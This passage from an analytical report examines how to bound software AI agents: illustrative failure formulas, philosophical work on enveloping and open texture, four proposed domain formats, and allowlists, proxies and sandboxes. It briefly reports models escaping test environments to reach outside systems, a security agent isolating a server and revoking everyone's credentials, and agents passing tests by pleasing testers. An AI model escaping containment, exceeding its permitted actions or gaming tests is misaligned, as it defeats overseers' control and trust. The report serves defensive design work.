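As the shop's overall failure rate showed, the gain from a smaller domain also depends on what reaches the agent from outside it. A second formula, offered purely as an illustration, counts the unruled cases that the agent acts on. Let *r*(in) be the number of situations inside the domain that reach the agent, and *r*(out) the number of situations outside it that reach the agent anyway. Let *c* be the share of in-domain cases that the rules cover, and *d* the share of out-of-domain situations that the agent recognises and passes on. Then

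unruled cases acted on = *r*(in) × (1 − *c*) + *r*(out) × (1 − *d*).

In an invented example, the shop's agent at first handles all 10,000 messages a month, and its rules cover 97% of them. Nothing counts as outside the domain, so the agent also acts on the 300 messages that no rule covers. The shop then narrows the domain to 8,000 of these messages and writes simpler rules that cover 99.9% of them, which leaves 8 uncovered. Forms and filters send 1,800 of the other 2,000 messages to staff, but 200 still reach the agent. If it recognises 80% of those as outside the domain, it acts on the remaining 40. The agent now acts on 48 messages without a rule instead of 300, and five-sixths of the 48 come from outside the domain.

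Perfect rules for the 8,000 messages would now prevent 8 more errors, whereas raising the recognition rate from 80% to 90% would prevent 20. A domain can also make things worse if it isn't enforced. Suppose the shop simplifies its rules but doesn't keep the other 2,000 messages away from the agent. At the same recognition rate of 80%, the agent would act on 8 + 400 = 408 cases that no rule covers, over a hundred more than before the change. It would have to recognise about 85% of the outside messages to do as well as before.

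The formula is rough. It counts every unrecognised leak as a case that no rule covers, although the refund rules will sometimes happen to fit. It leaves out the cost of the 1,800 messages that staff now answer, and it gives a misdirected kettle refund the same weight as an ignored fire hazard.

The share *c* is also hard to measure. The rules cover every case in the four-case table, but a refund to a dead man should still count against them. The shop could estimate *c* only by having people review a sample of the agent's decisions, and reviewers who disagreed about which facts should matter would arrive at different figures.

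### Shaping the environment to suit the machine

A shop can reduce leaks by improving the agent's judgement or by changing its surroundings so that fewer odd situations arise. The philosopher Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls the second approach enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, and factories have long built envelopes around their robots. Floridi argues that people are now enveloping the wider world without fully noticing. On his account, driverless vehicles were having less trouble getting around by 2011 because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because they had become intelligent.

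Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turns this observation into a condition for using AI. He argues that people may use a machine-learning system whose reasoning nobody can explain, provided they know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, and constrain it accordingly. A humanoid robot that washed dishes in an ordinary kitchen would fail this test because it would keep meeting new situations. It might scour a nonstick pan or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. The instruction "wash the dishes" also leaves unclear whether it should look for dirty cups around the house. A robot vacuum cleaner does much better because its owner can survey the one floor it works on, whereas a robot that guided blind people through a city could meet too many situations to survey.

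If nobody can rule out novel situations, Robbins requires that the outputs be harmless whatever happens. His example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. It can only output a legal move, so it would do no harm even if someone fed it live surveillance video from all over the world. Driverless cars also meet endless new situations, but their outputs can kill people.

This requirement limits the damage that each case the rules don't cover can do, while the domain boundary limits the number of such cases. If the refund agent can only return up to 100 dollars to the original means of payment or pass a message to staff, even badly misreading a customer's message does fairly little damage. An agent that writes its own replies is harder to make harmless, since any sentence it writes could do damage. For example, telling the man with the scorched wall that his heater is fine could do more damage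 than any refund.

Robbins judges harm by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the machine. He approves of a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without the program. That seems right only as long as the people who take the calls stay as alert as before. If they come to rely on the program, a patient they would have saved could die because it missed the signs. The same applies to the shop's staff if they stop reading messages because the agent usually forwards the important ones.

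Some of Robbins's 2019 conclusions now look too strict. He held that a machine is unethical to use if its envelope is too difficult to build, and he counted driverless cars among these machines. The UN forum that approved global regulations for fully automated driving in 2026 evidently disagreed. He also dismissed general AI, which his conditions would rule out, as "not even on the horizon". Companies now routinely build agents on language models that accept almost any text and can carry out many kinds of task. The envelope therefore has to come from the system around the model, and its quality depends on that system.

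Robbins wants people to envelop both the parts of a system and the whole. In a driverless car, each component may have clear inputs and outputs while the car as a whole does not. This matters for software agents too. The shop's refund tool may accept only an order number and an amount, but an agent that can combine it with email and a customer database has a much larger range of outputs than any one tool. Several agents working together would add joint cases that none of their separate rules list.

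Enveloping also burdens the people inside the envelope. Floridi warns that technologies may force people to adjust to them because that is the best, or the only, way to make things work. According to Robbins, a full envelope for driverless cars would mean keeping pedestrians and cyclists off the roads, and some envelopes may not be worth having. The shop might envelop its agent with a web form that offers a fixed list of reasons for a return. The woman whose father has died would then have to choose between "wrong size" and "changed my mind". The agent would receive only cases that its rules cover, so the shop's records would show no unruled ones. Her situation would be the same, but staff would be less likely to hear of it. Shaping the environment can therefore remove unruled cases or merely hide them, and records kept inside the envelope won't distinguish the two.

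Online shops were already among the more enveloped environments before they used AI agents. Floridi (2013) notes that some of the pressing problems in e-commerce, cyber-security and financial markets arise in highly enveloped environments, where all the relevant data are machine-readable. A fraudster who uses a stolen password meets every condition that a shop's software checks.

### Micro-worlds and open texture

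The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, regarded the move to small domains as a retreat. His lecture notes (Dreyfus, 1998) describe researchers' attempts to write common sense down as rules. One rule was roughly that people who have something don't want another one. It is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions too, such as a person who already has too many marbles, and these have exceptions in turn. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had thought that about 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense, but a generation later he called AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on. Dreyfus reports that researchers responded by turning to micro-worlds, areas in which a program can solve its problems without common sense.

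The shop only wants its refunds handled properly, so this criticism of research into general intelligence affects it only at the boundary of the domain. Choosing between the four rows of the refund table takes no common sense, but deciding whether a message belongs in the table at all may take a good deal. A program can't recognize that "it came the day after Dad's funeral" matters unless it has some grasp of what a funeral is. In the illustrative formula, a micro-world can push *c* close to 100% without making *d* any easier to improve. The shop can avoid this problem only where a mechanical check, such as a login or a price limit, can sort the messages.

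*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* argues that rule-based AI cannot produce expert systems as good as human experts, even in the systems' own fields. If so, common sense or something like it also matters inside the domain. This objection would be serious for a narrow medical diagnosis system, but it matters less for a refund table that a new employee could apply on the first day.

Dreyfus's examples come from programs whose developers typed in facts and rules. A language model learns much of what those programs lacked from its training text, and it would usually notice that a funeral matters. This weakens his objection considerably, since the model is better at recognizing outside cases. But developers can't read through what a model has learned as they could a list of rules, so it is hard to foresee mistakes such as one model taking street art for a bus.

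Friedrich Waismann raised a different objection, which applies inside any domain, however small. In 1945 he argued that most empirical concepts, those we apply on the basis of observation, are "not delimited in all possible directions" (quoted in *Open Texture and Analyticity*). He called this open texture. In his example, quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, people define gold to distinguish it from certain other metals and alloys. That is enough for their present needs, but they overlook other directions in which they haven't defined it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into the theory of law. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a toy car.

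According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. The shop can replace "a recent purchase" with "bought within the last 30 days". "Bought" then looks precise until a customer wants to return something he won in the shop's prize draw, and "returned" until a parcel on its way back burns in the delivery van. The shop can write a rule for each of these cases once it has thought of them. But according to Waismann, as Margalit presents him in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how a term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage them all.

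An axiological gap arises because a property is missing from the list, but in the prize case the property is listed and its value is unsettled, so the case doesn't clearly belong in any row of the table. Narrowing the domain can't remove this kind of doubt, because the shop still has to describe the remaining cases in words. Some of those words now also define the domain. If the domain requires a request "from the account holder", any doubt about who counts as the account holder becomes a doubt about whether the agent should handle the case at all.

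The objection correctly shows that hard cases are always possible, but it gives no reason to think they are frequent. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, and people have managed well without deciding whether it would still be a cat. If prizes come up once in 10,000 requests, they would add one case without a rule to a total of 300 or 48.

Software can partly avoid the problem of open texture. According to Zeifert, Waismann contrasted open texture with the closed texture of mathematical concepts, and much of the data in a shop's system is close to mathematical. For example, a database either contains an order with a timestamp from the last 30 days or it doesn't. If the agent checks for such an order instead of answering "did she buy it recently?", its decision no longer involves doubt. Someone still has to judge what the records represent, such as whether an order record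 for a free prize stands for a purchase. Much of the enveloping of software consists of replacements like this one. They probably help software more than they could help a car, which has to judge from its sensors what is in the road.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects to Waismann's argument partly because he doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The shop needs to separate them to know how to handle a doubtful request. If staff don't know whether a parcel burned before or after the courier signed for it, they can ask the courier. But if they know exactly what happened and still can't tell whether the item counts as returned, more information won't help and someone at the shop has to decide.

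## Domain descriptions proposed for software agents

The online shop chose the attributes of its refund agent's domain itself, and only its staff have to understand them. An auditor who assesses agents from many companies needs a common format, like the one ISO 34503 gives vehicle engineers. At least four proposals for such a format have appeared since 2023, and all explicitly borrow the ODD from driving. They differ mainly in what they put inside the domain: sources of harm, situations, permitted actions or safeguards.

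### Assessing a use, not a model

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of a general model without an ODD. A model that accepts almost any request has too many possible applications and harms for an assessor to work through. Without an ODD, a developer also can't tell when the system has left the conditions in which it behaves as intended. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She concludes that assessors should examine each intended use separately and needn't first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

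The claim that general models can't be assessed is probably too strong. A tester doesn't need to name an application to check whether a model gives instructions for making a poison, and a bad result would matter in almost any use. But Khlaaf's argument is convincing about the much harder task of showing that a system is safe, which means ruling out harms across all its uses. A general test also wouldn't show whether the model can handle the shop's refunds.

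Her taxonomy has five categories. The application is the field of use, and she lists 17, such as health, law and finance. Users and agents include end users, the people whose data the system processes, the workers who label training data, and nine roles for a "human in the loop". The vector is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code or an interface. The last two categories are protected characteristics, such as race or disability, and assets, such as data, money and staff.

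An assessor picks an application, goes through the combinations of the other categories and enters each hazard in a table. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the data under-represent some groups, so the program may miss a cancer on non-white skin. The assessor then rates the hazard's severity and likelihood, asks for a mitigation and rates the hazard again. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood, because a machine-learning model's design does not determine what it learns.

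Khlaaf's categories prompt people to look for hazards. Unlike a car's ODD, which determines whether the car may drive, they include no rule for classifying a particular photograph as inside or outside the domain. The categories also overlap, as she acknowledges. Data, for example, appears as both a vector and an asset. A developer could use the finished table to set limits, such as refusing photographs of skin tones missing from the training data, but would have to derive those limits separately.

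### Situations and responses in one set

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, define a boundary that a machine could check. They work on cyber defence, where agents detect attacks and respond to them, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. Such a response can take down an important service if the agent has misread the situation. SecODD therefore limits the responses as well as the circumstances:

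ODD ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses.

Each element of the domain combines what the agent does, what it acts on, when it acts, and how sensitive the data are. Kang and colleagues give an example of what a company might declare.

| Dimension | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers not used in production, sandboxed accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
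| Time windows | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
| Data sensitivity | Public, internal, low-sensitivity personal data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across a whole organisation, change policies across several |

The consequences of leaving the domain depend on the dimension in which the agent leaves it. Acting on a production asset requires two approvals, sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit authorisation beforehand, and an agent without up-to-date information about planned changes may only advise.

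This is the same construction as the membership function for a vehicle, except that the agent's own action is now one of the coordinates. Write *s* for a situation, meaning an asset, a time window and a level of sensitivity. The responses allowed in that situation are

*P*(*s*) = {*p* : (*s*, *p*) is in the ODD}.

If *P*(*s*) is empty, the situation is outside the domain. If *P*(*s*) contains some responses but not the one the agent wants, the situation is inside the domain, but the agent lacks the authority for that response. An agent that may not isolate a server might still be allowed to slow its traffic, whereas an agent in a situation outside its domain should probably leave the decision to a person. In their audit, Kang and colleagues put both failures under a single heading, "ODD".

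They also add a predicate Φ, a test that depends on current conditions such as the severity of the incident. In their example, the agent may temporarily isolate a production computer that the fixed domain excludes if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the system in a trustworthy state. But their formal definition applies Φ only to combinations already in the ODD, so on a literal reading the predicate could never add one. Under the clearer audit rule, an action passes if it satisfies either the declared ODD or Φ.

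An exception of this kind makes the domain less rigid, but it also widens the domain when a mistake would do the most harm. Whether the exception applies depends on how the agent interprets the incident, and one of the paper's scenarios shows how that interpretation can be wrong.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

A company approves a bulk migration of files on a critical application server. The migration renames large numbers of files, which is a common sign of ransomware, so a security agent cuts the server off from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the account under which the server's software runs. This interrupts a service that customers use.

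Kang and colleagues audit this incident on four points and find fault only with the ODD, because the company's declaration omitted the migration window. The records were complete enough to reconstruct what happened, a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and the company had rehearsed how to undo the response. They hold the company mainly responsible because it had not connected the agent to its schedule of planned changes, but they also assign some blame to the supplier and the infrastructure provider. In future, the agent should advise rather than act when it lacks information about planned changes, and it should need two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything.

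The scenario shows the limits of a restrictive default. Auditors who know about the migration can use the default afterwards to place the agent's action outside the domain. But the agent had no information about the migration, so it presumably saw a normal working day with an attack in progress. The example declaration in the table would have done better because it lists migration windows and also limits the agent to giving advice whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. A program can check whether a record is missing much more easily than it can work out what the record would have contained.

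The exception predicate might have made things worse. Mass renaming looks like strong evidence of ransomware, which is one of the exception's two conditions. If the other had also been met, the agent could have isolated the server under the framework's rules. Requiring a second independent sign, as Kang and colleagues recommend, would reduce this risk unless the migration produced both signs.

The scenario also shows how hard it is to classify actions consistently. Kang and colleagues treat the whole response as reversible, which allows the agent to act without approval. Yet elsewhere they give freezing such an account on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action, which needs prior authorisation. Companies that use the taxonomy are likely to classify actions inconsistently too.

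To organise the question of responsibility after an incident, Kang and colleagues propose the score

*L* = *αo* + *β*(1 − *p*) + *γv*,

where *o* is 1 if the action was outside the declared ODD and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden it in time, and *v* is 1 if the company materially failed one of seven conditions of due care. Policymakers choose the weights. A higher score means that the company that deployed the agent bears more of the responsibility, but the score doesn't set damages.

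With invented weights of *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3 and *γ* = 0.2, and with *p* = 0.9, the migration incident scores 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.53. If the company had declared that the agent may isolate any server at any time, the same incident would score 0.03. Kang and colleagues partly guard against this by making independent testing within the declared domain one of the due-care conditions, since a wider domain needs more testing. But with these weights, a company that declared everything and skipped the tests would still score 0.23. The incentive to do this disappears only if *γ* is at least as large as *α*.

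In a second scenario, the clocks on a company's systems drift after maintenance, so its one-time login codes stop working. An agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. Kang and colleagues again find that the ODD left out a condition. This time, their main remedy is to remove the agent's ability to revoke credentials across the organisation. The agent then cannot repeat the mistake, even when logins fail for a reason nobody has listed.

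### A claim about one deployment

Khlaaf wanted assessors to examine each use. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, go further and examine each deployment, meaning one configuration of model, tools, credentials and environment with an accountable owner. The same product poses a different risk with read-only access to test data than with access to live accounts. The paper, a working draft from September 2026, is meant to fill a gap left in April 2026, when the US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. The paper credits participants in a working group on AI in finance set up by MLCommons, a non-profit best known for AI benchmarks.

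A Profile contains the claim that an agent works reliably within a stated scope. The scope of a deployment *D* is

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

*T* is the autonomy tier, which runs from T0, a tool that only reads or suggests, to T4, a system that acts without anyone approving its actions at the time. Each tier has its own fallback. The tier depends on how people supervise the agent in practice, as well as on how the software is configured. If a bank requires staff to approve every material action but the logs show that they do so reflexively, the agent belongs in a higher tier.

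*O* is the ODD in a narrower sense, covering the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases, including complaint handling, mortgage origination and margin calls, and expect the list to grow. The agent should recognise when a request falls outside its use case. For example, a market research agent should refuse an instruction to handle a margin call.

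*A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action. There are twelve classes, and the main principle of the ordering is how hard an action is to undo:

1. reading records
2. analysing them
3. drafting text for a person
4. recommending a decision
5. writing internal notes
6. committing internal changes, such as closing a case
7. contacting people outside the institution
8. making bounded transactions, such as blocking a card
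9. moving funds
10. filing documents with a regulator
11. changing access rights or infrastructure
12. creating other agents or delegating to them

The last of these, *C*, is the control envelope, the set of safeguards around the agent. Hsu and colleagues list 55 of them, including spending caps, approval gates and logs that nobody can alter, but don't tell an institution which to choose. Assessors record the chosen safeguards and test whether they exist in the running system.

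In a worked example, an agent helps a bank's analysts with alerts about possible money laundering. It may read case data, analyse transactions, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve any action on the case. It may not close cases, freeze accounts, contact customers or file reports. The domain covers two patterns of laundering, structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid notice) and moving money rapidly through accounts. It excludes sanctions evasion, terrorist financing and laundering through trade. Inventing a fact in a draft counts as a failure, however well the agent does on average.

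The prohibited list can't name everything. In another example, for a coding agent, moving funds is on neither list. Hsu and colleagues settle such cases by rejecting the claim if the agent's credentials permit any class outside *A*⁺. This default is restrictive, but unlike the one for vehicles, it is often something an auditor can check by reading a permissions file. The classes still need interpretation. The online shop's refund of up to 100 dollars to the original card could be a bounded transaction or a movement of funds. Hsu and colleagues expect committees to spend a lot of time on such borderline cases.

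The claim also expires. Both worked examples give a Profile one month, or less if something material changes first. The changes that ordinarily void a Profile are:

- extending the agent to a new ODD
- adding a class of action with more serious consequences
- removing a critical safeguard
- giving the agent new access
- changing how several agents delegate to one another
- changing the model, or the software around it, in a way that could alter the behaviour that assessors tested

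Where a bank builds many agents on one platform, losing the platform's own Profile voids those of all the agents that rely on it.

An ODD for a car doesn't lapse in this way, because it stays the same until engineers redesign the feature. The supplier of a language model, however, can change an agent's behaviour without any decision by the bank. The list of voiding changes addresses this difference, but it depends on the bank knowing its own systems. If someone added a permission without recording it, a void Profile would still look valid. Hsu and colleagues also don't say which changes require a full new evaluation and which need only a few tests.

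Profiles have three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the institution compiles the claim from its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest of the levels for autonomy, ODD, actions and safeguards, so a profile with an untested domain stays at Level 1 even if its permissions were tested thoroughly.

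### Certified states and degrees of freedom

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude that an agent needs three separate layers of checks, which no single filter can replace, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. Before the agent acts, a checker can compare its plan with the user's instructions and with policy. It can tell whether current conditions allow the plan only after observing the world. Whether the agent stays within its limits becomes clear only as it carries out the plan.

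The ODD belongs to the middle layer and is a certified subset of *W*, the set of all world states that the agent could reach. Of its five dimensions, the physical covers geometry and obstacles, the perceptual covers sensors and visibility, and the contextual covers conditions such as time of day and crowding. Bensalem and colleagues take these three from established descriptions of ODDs. They add governance, which concerns who may authorise what, and a social dimension that includes privacy and restricted roles. In their example, a caregiver asks a care robot directed by a language model to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. The robot could easily drive into room 15, but staff have closed it for a clinical procedure, so the middle layer blocks that part of the plan. The corridor to room 12 is dark but still inside the domain, as long as the robot drives slowly.

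The slower speed illustrates the other half of the proposal. An autonomy envelope sets how much freedom the agent has inside its domain:

*E*(*ŵ*) = (*L*, Π, *H*).

*ŵ* is the estimated state of the world, *L* the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. In J3016 the level of automation belongs to the feature, but here it can change with the situation. During a product recall, for example, the shop could keep refund requests for the recalled heater inside the domain but limit the agent to drafting replies for staff to send.

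The layer gives a yes-or-no verdict on the ODD, and the same estimate always gets the same verdict. A separate score for the risk of being outside the domain determines how large a safety margin to leave. The ODD is a set of states of the world, but the layer tests only the estimate, so it has the same weakness as the test *m*(*d*(*w*)). If the robot's sensors miss the sign on room 15, a consistent rule still gives the wrong verdict.

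Bensalem and colleagues express the probability that the whole system is safe as the product of three probabilities: that the plan check succeeds, that the ODD check succeeds given that the plan check has, and that the checks during execution succeed given both. With invented values of 98%, 97% and 99%, the product is about 94%. They concede that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well for agents built on language models. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical bounds don't apply directly. One language model may also underlie several layers, so a single fault could make them all fail. If the supplier replaces the model, all the estimates must be redone. Hsu and colleagues handle the same problem by voiding a Profile.

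The third layer monitors speed, force and distance many times a second, but a program that issues refunds has no physical movement to monitor. For the shop, the closest equivalent might be a limit on refunds per minute. So the argument about the timing of information applies to software, but many of the detailed mechanisms in the execution layer don't.

### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | What it bounds | Formal object | Who declares it | Evidence offered |
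|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | A risk assessment for one use of an AI system | Five sets of categories that serve as columns in a hazard table | Developers, deployers or auditors | Three example hazards |
| Kang and colleagues | Automated responses to cyber attacks | A subset of assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses, with a predicate for exceptions | The organisation that deploys the agent | Two invented incidents with illustrative audits |
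| Hsu and colleagues | One deployed agent at a financial institution | Autonomy tier, ODD, permitted and prohibited actions, and safeguards, with evidence and an expiry date | The institution, with a named owner's signature | Two illustrative claims |
| Bensalem and colleagues | Where an agent may carry out a plan, and with how much freedom | A certified subset of world states, with an autonomy envelope | Whoever certifies the middle layer | One worked example with a care robot |

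The formats differ in how they connect actions to situations. In SecODD, a company can allow the agent to isolate laptops but only raise alerts about servers. In the three-layer design, the permitted actions can change from one moment to the next. A Profile has one set of permitted actions, *A*⁺, for its whole domain, so the company would need two Profiles or an extra safeguard to treat laptops and servers differently. A Profile is easier to audit, because an assessor can compare *A*⁺ with the agent's credentials without knowing anything about the cases it handles. To check a SecODD declaration, an assessor has to establish what the situation was.

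*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect, from autonomy, meaning how far it acts without people. One reason to keep them separate is that human approval doesn't make an action, such as a payment, any easier to undo. The two still constrain each other in practice. When people check less, they correct fewer errors, so the agent's powers have to shrink to what the model can handle reliably. The paper sketches this trade-off as a set of curves but claims no formal relationship.

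### What carries over from driving

Much of the logic of vehicle ODDs carries over to software agents. Developers can attach a declared domain to one configuration, just as each feature has its own ODD under J3016. They can define the domain as a subset of the possible combinations of attribute values, which allows conditions that link attributes, and treat anything they don't mention as outside it. Including what the machine does isn't entirely new either, since the vehicle on the military base had a speed limit in its ODD and the harvester needed a layer for its work process.

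Driving is one task, so a taxonomy of roads can serve every carmaker. Software agents do many tasks, and a bank's description of mortgage applications is no use to a hospital. Hsu and colleagues' 52 use cases cover a single industry, and each varies by customer group, data sensitivity, cost of failure and jurisdiction. Three customer groups, three levels of sensitivity and five jurisdictions would give 52 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 2,340 combinations, before counting differences in cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues accept that a standard can fix only the format of these descriptions, and that institutions have to write them one at a time.

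The conditions that software agents meet also differ from those on roads. Some are more exact than a sensor's measurement of rain, such as the age of an order or the sensitivity label on a file. Others depend on meaning or on what people have agreed. For example, the same burst of renamed files can come from an attack or from a migration that another department approved. Roads have a few conditions like this, such as an unmarked closure, but they are a large part of the work for an agent that reads messages and records.

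In the money-laundering example, the agent's domain includes structuring and excludes terrorist financing, but an alert that begins as suspected structuring may turn out to involve terrorist financing. Finding out requires the very investigation the agent is meant to help with, whereas a car can usually detect rain during the journey. The bank could instead define the domain by the rule that triggered the alert, which a program can check exactly, but the agent would then receive terrorist financing cases whenever they triggered a structuring rule.

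Other people can also choose the conditions to deceive the agent. An attacker has reason to make an intrusion look like routine maintenance, whereas nobody disguises the weather to mislead an automated car. Kang and colleagues list this among the limits of the comparison with vehicles, and add that an attacker may also target the logs and safeguards. Estimates of how often an agent meets cases outside its domain are less stable than weather forecasts, because people can respond to the boundary once they know where it is.

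Finally, a user's request often says too little to place it inside or outside any domain. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, gives the example of asking an agent to prepare for a business trip. Park argues that developers can't fully specify such an agent in advance and should instead write an "agentic job description" that sets its jurisdiction and working context. The system would then fill in the details for each request from company policy and past records. This seems realistic, but it makes the domain harder to test, because part of the specification exists only once the request arrives. Park supports the idea with two conceptual case studies, on business travel and industrial equipment.

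A description of the domain also doesn't establish that the rules inside it are complete. The shop could check its four refund cases one by one because it had written them out. The finance proposal comes closest to this for a larger domain, since its testers record which conditions, actions and safeguards they have tried and flag the gaps. But the institution may still have no rule for a situation that was tested, because an agent can pass a test just by giving an answer the tester likes.

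### Use so far

These proposals have very little evidence from the field behind them. Kang and colleagues state that their pass and fail marks come from applying the framework to assumed incidents, not from measurements in a working security centre. Khlaaf, and Bensalem and colleagues, present their work as position papers. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile Profiles for real deployments. They also propose testing their vocabulary by checking whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words, but they haven't done this yet. If the descriptions differed, nobody could be sure that the boundary meant the same thing to a bank and its regulator.

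No bank appears to have published a Profile for a working agent by late November 2026, and it is unclear whether any organisation uses the other three formats. Several large and mid-sized US banks have begun to constrain their agents in other ways, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They are separating agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials and limiting how long they can keep working. The banks are responding to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environments and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't connect these measures to any of the four proposals.

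In the terms of a Profile, these are limits on actions and safeguards, not descriptions of the cases an agent may handle. The banks may have started with these because whether a credential opens a system doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the situation.

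## Enforcing the boundary with allowlists, sandboxes and task scopes

Banks that restrict their agents' credentials are applying ideas developed for shared computers half a century ago. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Three of them explain most of what software can do to enforce a domain.

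### Defaults, privileges and checks

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a program can reach only what a rule allows. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate task fails and somebody complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden things and forgets an entry, the program keeps its access, and normal use doesn't reveal the mistake.

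A fail-safe default is a restrictive default that software enforces. The campus shuttle's restrictive ODD excluded cyclists on paper, but cyclists could still ride onto the campus. If a company leaves its payroll system off the list of systems an agent may use, the agent can't open it, even if nobody thought about payroll.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges its job needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

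The first example in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" is an airline reservations clerk, who may make bookings, and cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply, but can't print the list of everyone on a flight. If the police ask for the list, the request must go to the right level of management. The clerk needs no rule about requests from police, journalists or passengers' spouses, because he can't print the list for anybody.

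Automated vehicles have a similar boundary in the geofence, a limit drawn on a map. The car can cross it only by driving, so its software can prevent that by planning no route across it. The software has less control over weather. It can refuse to start a journey when the forecast is bad, but if rain falls on the way, it has to detect the rain and respond. A software agent meets both kinds of condition. Access controls can limit which systems it opens, but they don't determine what people write to it or what text is on the pages it may read, so it has to detect and respond to problems there, much as the car does with rain.

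### Lists of tools and addresses

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that books business trips. Lena asks it for a return flight from Hamburg to Lisbon, out on 12 May and back on 14 May, for at most 600 euros.

The simplest boundary is a tool allowlist. Developers give the agent a few tools, such as searching for flights, booking a flight and reading the user's calendar, and the program that runs the tools checks each call against the list before running it. If a colleague asks the agent to change the bank account his salary is paid into, the agent has no tool for doing so, even if the developers never foresaw the request.

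The list lets through every use of a listed tool, including a booking for the wrong day or the wrong person. It also relies on the tools staying the same. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that a company can read the code of a tool that runs on its own computers and fix the version, but the operator of a remote tool can change what it does after the company has approved it. If the flight-booking service starts adding travel insurance to every booking, the list still admits it under the old name. A restrictive ODD has the same gap if it automatically admits new kinds of T-junction. Anthropic keeps reviewing the remote tools in its directory and advises companies to treat any others as untrusted and try them on invented data first.

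A network allowlist restricts which destinations an agent can connect to. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Programs that the agent starts can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay that runs outside their control. The proxy checks each requested domain against an approved list and prompts the user about any new domain.

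The travel company might approve one airline, one hotel site and its own calendar. Lena's agent then never meets a counterfeit booking site, or a new comparison site whose prices exclude luggage. But it can still meet anything on the approved sites, and much of a hotel site is descriptions and reviews written by strangers. The agent may read on one page that the hotel takes only cash, and on another that it has closed for repairs. The proxy allows both pages because they share an approved domain name.

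### Isolated execution

A sandbox limits what a program can affect, whatever the program does. Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox from operating system features that check each attempt to open a file or a network connection. A program in the sandbox may read and write in the current working folder, but can't modify anything outside it. The limits also cover any programs it starts. Anthropic considers file and network limits effective only together, because each protects the other.

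This prevents a large class of unforeseen effects. If the travel agent writes a short program to compare fares and a bug in it deletes files, only files in the working folder can be lost. Nobody has to list the possible bugs in advance. The program can still damage files inside the folder, so Lena may lose her expense receipts if she keeps them there. Anthropic therefore offers three folder settings for Cowork, its product for general office work: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting.

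A sandbox can hold a draft itinerary until somebody has looked at it, but it can't contain a flight booking, which has to take effect at the airline. When an agent's job is to change things outside the sandbox, isolation protects its surroundings from side effects but does little about the intended change itself.

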